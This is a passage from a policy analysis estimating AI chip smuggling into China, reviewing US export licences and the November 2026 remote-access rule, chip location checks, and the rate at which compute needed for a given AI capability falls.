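The allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed, then reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that went elsewhere. It used separate ranges for the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases and assumed that about 80% of what has been reported is accurate.

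With the middle of each range, the 282,000 H100e shrink to about 150,000. The total then depends on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become public:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The same evidence therefore gives a total eight times as high at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%. Epoch AI uses a median rate of about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. With an upper limit of 60%, the smallest total in the table would be a third higher and the largest would not change.

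The median detection rate of 25% comes partly from studies of other crimes. Researchers have estimated that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI thinks chip smuggling resembles these more than it resembles drug smuggling, because investigators who catch one repeat offender can often find records of earlier deals. This is a reasonable argument for a rate above 10%, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 20% or 50%, and the estimated total would be 2.5 times as large at 20% as at 50%.

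The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of the alleged computing power, so the estimated total also depends heavily on whether Megaspeed's 50,000 chips reached China. At a detection rate of 25%, the total would be about 430,000 H100 equivalents if none of them did and 790,000 if all of them did. Dividing by a detection rate would exaggerate the total if the schemes investigators miss tend to be small.

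Epoch AI's median for this half is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### From sellers to a total

The other half begins with the market inside China:

total = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through sellers

The counts of sellers come from newspapers. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and spoke to 25 of them. The next month, the New York Times found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024. For 2025, when fewer reporters counted them, it widens the range to between 20 and 200.

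The volume per seller is much less certain. Some sellers had a few dozen chips a month, while others described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one mentioned a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumes that each seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a range taken from CNAS. Epoch AI also allows for some much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in those months, almost $400 million through a single company.

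Some Chinese companies probably arrange their own imports without a seller whom journalists could find, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers. If 75 sellers each handled 2,000 chips a year, they would handle 150,000 in all, which implies a total of about 183,000 smuggled chips, close to Epoch AI's combined estimate of 169,000 for 2024. But averages of 1,000 or 4,000 chips per seller would also fit the newspaper reports, and would halve or double the total.

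This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two halves

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach someone in China, so the two methods should give similar estimates. Their estimates are similar, which is somewhat reassuring, but the intervals are so wide that they would overlap even if one median were several times the other.

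Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Each distribution has a long upper tail, so the average is high whenever either draw is very high. This raises the combined median to 660,000, closer to the resale figure than the weights alone would suggest. Averaging also narrows the interval. The upper end of the combined estimate is about five and a half times the lower end, compared with roughly nine or ten times for each separate estimate.

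That narrowing is fully justified only if the errors in the two halves are unrelated. The main guesses, the detection rate and the volume per seller, are separate. But five small cases appear on both lists, and some of the servers in the Financial Times investigation may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Epoch AI's statement that the total is almost certainly above 300,000 also seems a little too strong, because its own diversion estimate goes as low as 180,000.

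Even at the bottom of the range, smuggling would be a major source of computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100 equivalents, four times what Huawei could make in 2026 if it had only Chinese memory.

In theory, 290,000 H100e could support about 19 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. But an unknown share of these chips is held in small groups by many different owners. A developer who bought 300 chips at a time would need 50 orders to collect 15,000 H100s, and someone might notice any one of them. Chips smuggled in bulk to a single customer would be a much more serious problem for an agreement than the same number spread among universities and small companies.

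### Estimates that share their inputs

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended this work to 2025. Epoch AI compared their medians with its own:

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
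| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The medians for both years differ slightly from the sums of the yearly medians, because medians of skewed estimates don't add up exactly.

The three estimates are close but not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the resale half of its estimate, along with much of CNAS's data on sellers. All three estimates depend on a small number of newspaper investigations from 2024, and if those reporters overestimated how much a typical seller handled, all three would be too high. The diversion half of Epoch AI's estimate is the most independent part, since it relies on court cases that mostly came later.

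The estimates differ more in H100e than in the number of chips because the researchers assumed different mixes of chip models. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, and CNAS about 67%, with older and slower A100s making up most of the rest. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Its average was therefore 1.7 H100e per chip, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's estimate, and this difference explains nearly half of the gap between the two estimates for that year. Blackwells appear prominently in the court records of the Supermicro case, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

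CNAS also calculated that smuggled chips provided about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's estimate of a third is much higher partly because it includes 2025, when it estimates that smuggled computing power tripled. In April 2025, the US restricted the H20, which removed a legal alternative and made smuggled chips more attractive.

### Smuggling in 2026

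No one has published a comparable estimate for 2026, but smuggling has continued. The university purchases that C4ADS found extend into January 2026, and the Taiwanese case involves B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

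The volume of smuggling may have risen or fallen in 2026. Epoch AI notes that the United States has relaxed some controls on paper, which could reduce the incentive to smuggle, and that investigators have broken up several large operations. But demand is probably still strong, since Huawei could hardly have raised its prices so sharply in 2026 if customers had easy access to enough Nvidia chips. If smugglers kept up their 2025 pace, they would add another 480,000 H100e in 2026 and bring the total above 1.1 million.

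No known smuggling operation in 2026 matches the scale of the Supermicro case, but this is only weak evidence that smuggling has declined. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began in 2023, and the charges came in March 2026, so a similar operation running now might not become public until 2028 or later.

Smugglers may also be changing their routes. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). These deals are not smuggling in themselves, but every extra owner makes it harder for the manufacturer and the government to track the chips.

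### More enforcement and better records

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Department of Commerce, has few resources compared with the smugglers. In 2025 CNAS put the bureau's annual enforcement budget at $55 million and the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million. Enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even though BIS had new controls on Russia and AI chips to enforce. The White House had requested $313 million for the whole bureau for 2026, up 64% from $191 million. CNAS argued that more enforcement would probably pay for itself in fines, since several cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million.

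More staff would let BIS visit more data centres, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest that the quality of inspections matters as much as their number. BIS also needs better records, and CNAS recommends that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. Oreskovic reports that Huang has blamed leaks on Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Records of each transfer would let investigators follow a chip beyond the first buyer.

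Informants could be especially useful because a large smuggling scheme needs many participants, from sales staff to brokers and warehouse workers. CNAS suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people who report violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The SEC has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. A bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would set up a similar programme for export controls.

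Manufacturers could also do more to prevent smuggling. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. That month, the US government also announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States.

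### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip could help to prove where it is. In a simple version, a trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most about 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is but never nearer, so a late reply justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. The method fails if the chip never answers, or if someone can copy its secret key and answer from somewhere else.

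CNAS recommends that chip designers add location checks in software and that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of export licences. The results would show which chips had disappeared and who had exported them. They would also allow a much better estimate of the number of smuggled chips than counting sellers and guessing a detection rate.

The Chip Security Act would require checks of some kind, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. In November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of bills on chip sales to China for the same package, according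 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His endorsement improves the chances of chip legislation in general, though Political Wire didn't name this bill.

The committee's version would give the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several methods, including location signals, statements by the owner and periodic inspections. The effect would depend heavily on its choice, because statements by owners would do little to stop a company already lying about its customers. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that periodic inspections would let owners prepare, and argues that inspectors should arrive unannounced or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The alleged use of dummy servers strongly supports this objection.

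The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to questions about it. The basic measurement is simple, so the harder problems are probably protecting the key and deciding what happens when a chip stops replying.

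Even a good location-check system would mostly affect future sales. Owners of chips already smuggled into China have no reason to install software that would reveal where the chips are, and an American law would not apply to chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. An agreement that included China could extend location checks to Chinese chips, but inspectors would still have to look for the chips smuggled in before the checks began, which probably total several hundred thousand H100e.

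## Chips sold under licence and computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can also get American computing power legally, by buying chips that the US government has licensed for sale to China or by renting chips in other countries. Governments can open or close both channels by changing a rule, and have done so repeatedly since early 2025. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted renting, and a day later Nvidia announced that it had stopped its licensed sales.

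### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the US limits of October 2023. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's speed, but its memory is slightly faster. It is therefore slow at training models and much better at running finished ones. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale. In July the government agreed to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from the chip in China. By then Chinese officials were raising security concerns about the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it, so few sales followed.

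The H200 is far more powerful. It has the same processor as the H100 with larger and faster memory, so it counts as one H100e. President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused such applications by default. Under the new policy, they would judge each one individually if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, while Nvidia's B300 is far over the limit at about 54,000.

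The rule also set conditions for each licence:

- Exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places.

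TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China had to pass through the United States first, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the US government approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. Mast, a critic of the sales, also alleges that Nvidia proposed to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

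If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The true figure depends on how many of them are AMD's. The 50% condition, under which a company can send China at most half as many chips of a given type as it ships to American customers, could have held back many of the remaining requests. To send 3.4 million chips of one type to China, a company would have to ship 6.8 million to American customers, but Nvidia is expected to make only 5.9 million AI chips of all types in 2026.

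### Approved by Washington, held up by Beijing

Most of the approved chips never reached Chinese data centres, because the Chinese government also has to let them in. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted them, but the government refused to approve large-scale imports because it was reluctant to depend more on American technology. It did let some through, and several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

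Nvidia's sales figures allow a second estimate of the number of chips. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. It did not publish the number of chips or their price. At an assumed $30,000 each, the sales would amount to 80,000 chips, compared with 96,000 at $25,000 and 60,000 at $40,000. Eight companies with 10,000 chips each would also have 80,000, so the two estimates are reasonably consistent. The number of chips would be lower if the revenue included complete servers or networking equipment.

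| Stage | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Requested in licence applications | 3.4 million |
| Approved by the US government | More than 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | About 80,000, at an assumed $30,000 each |

The Hong Kong stockpile is hard to reconcile with these sales. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the revenue Nvidia reported from these sales for the quarter. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in earlier quarters, or it may still own most of them and not have counted them as revenue. The sources may also have overestimated the number. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if Chinese customers already own the chips, Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time. The 600,000 H100e would add more than half as much computing power as Chinese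 companies owned at the end of 2025.

Beijing's policy made the H200 scarce and expensive on the mainland. A university paid 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each for two cards in October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), more than twice the price assumed above. One seller's quote for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year. Plenty of H200s were available just across the border, so a general shortage cannot explain those prices.

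Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November. She gave no reason and did not say whether it was permanent, but Nvidia left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Betz (2026) also reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. On the same day, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

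The January rule remained in force after Nvidia's decision, so the company could start selling again without any change in US law, but Beijing would still decide how many chips entered the country.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

For years, US export rules covered the movement of a chip but not its use over a network. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Shanghai could therefore use a restricted chip in Malaysia without anyone exporting anything to China.

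A company headquartered in China needs a licence to install advanced chips anywhere in the world, as BIS confirmed in guidance described in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The January rule kept the presumption that officials would refuse such licences. Without a licence, a Chinese developer could not lawfully fill its own data centre in Malaysia with restricted Nvidia chips, but it could be the main customer of a local company that lawfully owned such chips.

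Renting also gave Chinese developers better chips than they could import. The licences covered chips only up to the H200, while a data centre in Southeast Asia could offer Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast. The developer sends its training data and software to the data centre, runs the training there and downloads the finished model. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up only 1.6 terabytes and would download in just over 20 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. A government can cut off the developer's access to the rented chips the next day, but the developer keeps the model.

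No one has published a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that one company, Megaspeed, supplies Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If each was at least as fast as an H100, Megaspeed had more computing power than Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The share that served Chinese customers is not public.

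### The November 2026 rule

The United States now restricts the rental of computing power by controlling exports of the chips that provide it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left its old view of cloud services largely in place, but it now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips that will go into a data centre serving Chinese companies above a set limit. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipments. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which took effect on 19 November.

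The limit applies worldwide and covers customers whose headquarters, or whose parent company's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore still send chips to Malaysia without a country licence, but not if it knows it will rent more than the limit to Chinese customers there.

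Under the rule, a data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later switches to serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if it wasn't involved in the original export. Morrison Foerster notes that this still applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server. Another provision tightens checks on foundries and packaging firms that make advanced chips for designers in the countries that now need a licence. This could make it harder for a front company there to order processor dies, as Sophgo did for Huawei.

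Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some operators may dispute the government's view of whether their earlier arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements on this "contestable", and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 give the operators a good argument.

### What the limit of 12 million TPP allows

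The limit is an aggregate TPP of 12 million. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s

The same limit allows only about 222 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly three standard racks, because their very fast 4-bit arithmetic raises their TPP.

A developer with 758 H100s, running at 40% of their 8-bit peak, would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs at any one site. But in about two days the same chips could perform 10^23 operations, the old US reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The rule does little to stop a Chinese company from training such a model on rented chips.

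A developer might try to rent just under the limit at 20 data centres, which together would provide enough H100s for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations. The rule counts data centres as one if their operators network them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole, so 20 sites working on one training run would probably count as one. They would be harder to catch if they belonged to different operators that did not know about one another, since the requirement applies only when a party to the transaction has "knowledge" of the use. Running a finished model is easier to divide among sites, because each can hold its own copy and doesn't have to exchange data with the others. The limit is likely to restrict training much more than running chatbots.

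Operators must also find out who their customers really are. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's demand for "robust due diligence", including checks for indirect Chinese ownership. Shell companies have defeated such checks in the smuggling cases, and renting computing power requires no suspicious shipment for customs officers to intercept. But the operator can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and inspectors know where the building that houses the chips is.

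Stan reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which select the products or videos that each user sees. These systems can run on the same chips that train language models, so a customer could rent a large cluster for recommendations and use part of it for something else. The exemption therefore depends on knowing what the chips are doing, which outsiders would have difficulty determining.

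The rule could still change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services, and the government will decide how many licences to grant. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen two days later, as the rule took effect. Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), so the rule may partly have been a bargaining tool. It appears not to have changed as a result of the meeting.

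Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to bring remote access under export controls, Tang reports. If it became law, BIS could regulate the service directly instead of relying on its power over the chips.

### Whether sales slow down Chinese chipmakers

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long opposed the controls, and in April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument for selling is that every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys takes revenue and users from Huawei. Developers who keep using Nvidia's software also have less reason to help improve Huawei's.

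Opponents think sales mainly give China more computing power. In January 2026 Mast told a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely. The expert witnesses did not think China would take the lead soon, but they also warned that more American chips could greatly help its AI and military programmes (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). After a classified briefing in April, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, concluded that the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026)). Their statement contains no evidence that outsiders could use to check this conclusion.

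If Nvidia sold more chips, Huawei probably wouldn't make fewer in the next year or two. The supply of memory limits Huawei's output, and the company admits that it cannot meet demand. If some of its customers bought H200s instead, others would buy the Huawei chips.

Competition could still lower Huawei's prices. The planned 750,000 Ascend 950PRs would bring in about $6.7 billion at the price quoted at the start of 2026 and $8.9 billion at the later price of 80,000 yuan. If imports pushed the price back down, Huawei would lose about $2.2 billion in revenue on that chip. That is serious, but Huawei spent more than three times as much on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and the Chinese government has strong reasons to make up any shortfall.

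The 2024 spending also poses a problem for Huang's argument because Huawei invested heavily even though Chinese companies could still buy the H20 that year. However, the H20 was much weaker than the H200, so better American chips might have done more to discourage that investment. The timing gives some support to the view that controls speed up substitution, because Huawei had spent almost nothing on such equipment in 2022, when the first broad controls were just taking effect. But China had already set targets for chip self-sufficiency in 2015.

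Huang's argument is stronger for software. DeepSeek's work on running its models on Ascend chips will make those chips more useful to other companies. DeepSeek might have put less effort into this if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. The gains last because the software can be reused on later generations of Huawei's chips. Nobody has measured how much of this work would have happened anyway.

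If China received all 879,000 approved chips and they were H200s, they would add about 879,000 H100e of computing power. For the sales to leave China with no more computing power in the long run, they would have to reduce Huawei's output by roughly a year's production at its 2026 rate. Losing a couple of billion dollars and some software users seems unlikely to reduce output that much by 2028, when memory will probably still limit production.

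Beijing's purchasing policy makes such a loss even less likely. Its refusal to admit the H200 in large numbers suggests that Chinese officials agree with Huang that unlimited imports would hurt domestic chipmakers, which is why they won't allow them. They can admit enough American chips for work that Huawei's chips do badly, such as training large models, and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Sales on those terms add computing power where China needs it most and take very little business from Chinese companies.

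Repeated changes in US policy also make it commercially riskier for Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia. Companies that planned around the H20 lost their supply in April 2025, and those that planned around the H200 lost theirs in November 2026. Even if Nvidia resumes sales, its Chinese customers have good reason to keep paying for a domestic alternative.

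## How fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls

A developer that can't get more chips can still train more capable models on the ones it has, because better methods and training data keep reducing the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability. Most estimates put the reduction at between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the threefold rate, a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s would need more than three years of progress before it could match a training run of 10^26 operations, and at the sixtyfold rate it would need about ten months.

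### Defining the gain

Suppose that training a model to some level of ability takes C0 operations today. If better methods and data cut this requirement by a factor of r each year, the number of operations needed after t years is

C(t) = C0 / r^t

If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Some researchers instead give the halving time, which is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r months. This is 7.6 months when r = 3 and about two months when r = 60.

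Cheaper hardware is a separate gain from better methods. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. A developer can afford more operations, but the model still needs the same number. A limit set in operations or H100e already accounts for faster chips, but it can become too generous as methods improve.

The computing power needed to train a model with a given ability also falls at a different rate from the computing power needed to run it. The first determines who can build such a model, and the second determines how many copies its owner can use.

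### The standard estimate of about three times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, then fitted statistical models to separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of a later release date. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar yearly range of roughly two to six.

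The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. It also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If the most efficient developers also use the most computing power, the effects of the two are easy to confuse statistically, and the true rate could be several times lower or higher.

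Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with this problem by estimating each major developer's efficiency separately. They used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by the whole field cut the computing power needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last of three periods. This is about 3.4-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of those periods, which is close to the older estimate.

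But the same data can give much higher rates. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a fixed, fairly low score shrank 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it shrank almost 8,000-fold, or more than sixtyfold a year. The shared rate describes the typical model, while the other two follow the most efficient model at the time. That choice matters because efficiency varies so much between models. Even after adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their computing power as those at the 10th.

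### Catching up with an existing ability

For an agreement, the most efficient model may matter more than the typical one, because a single developer is enough to break a limit. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured how quickly the cheapest way of reaching an existing ability improves:

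1. Scher chose a series of levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. For each level, Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training computing than any model before them.
3. Scher fitted a line through those models to find how fast the minimum fell.

The computing power needed for a given ability fell 16-fold a year on the median trend line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the ability levels Scher considered most informative. Taking other research into account, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

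The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher and took about a tenth of the computing power to train. At that pace, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

The main weakness of Scher's method is that it fits each line to at most eight models, and sometimes to only two. The estimated fall was 30,000-fold a year for one level of ability and only twofold for another. Ho shows how such extreme rates can arise. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computing power. A line through those two models implies a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. The gap arose because Grok 4 was inefficient, not because the field improved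 fivefold in that month. Scher repeated the analysis with one model removed at a time, and most of the rates stayed high, so a single outlier can't explain the result. Even so, the median of 16 is more trustworthy than the average of 60.

Several things could explain why these rates are so much higher than threefold.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived during the period Scher studied. Ho cites an estimate that they improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training computing power would. Spread over two years, this tenfold gain from post-training is a factor of about 3.2 a year. Multiplied by threefold annual progress in pre-training, that would make about 9.5 a year. However, some of the computing power saved in training is instead needed to run the model.

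In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the records usually include only the small model's computing. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computing. The developer of the small model does save computing, but someone must have trained the stronger model first.

**Benchmark targeting.** Developers increasingly prepare their models for the kinds of questions in well-known tests, and the test questions can leak into the training data. A model from 2025 may then match an older one's score without being as useful in other work. Of the explanations, only this one would make the measured gain partly false.

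Better data is another explanation. Ho's own best guess is that efficiency, counting both pre-training and post-training, rises tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho also gives a reason to doubt this rate, which is that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. A simpler comparison suggests a lower rate of two to five times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a standard knowledge test.

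### Better data or better algorithms

The word "algorithmic" may be misleading, because much of the gain appears to come from data. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but noted that new architectures and training methods had recently begun to contribute more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with only 3.7-fold for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

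The newer text came from much larger collections of web pages, from which software selected the passages that best improve a model. Using the newest text and the newest recipe together gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is well below threefold a year. Patel and Han say this is because their models were too small to benefit from some of the newer methods, and because they did not test synthetic data, written by other models, or text bought from human experts. They also warn that filtering might help large models less, because large models can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm.

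Another check comes from nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post by a writer without experience of training language models, suggests how the gain might break down:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data)

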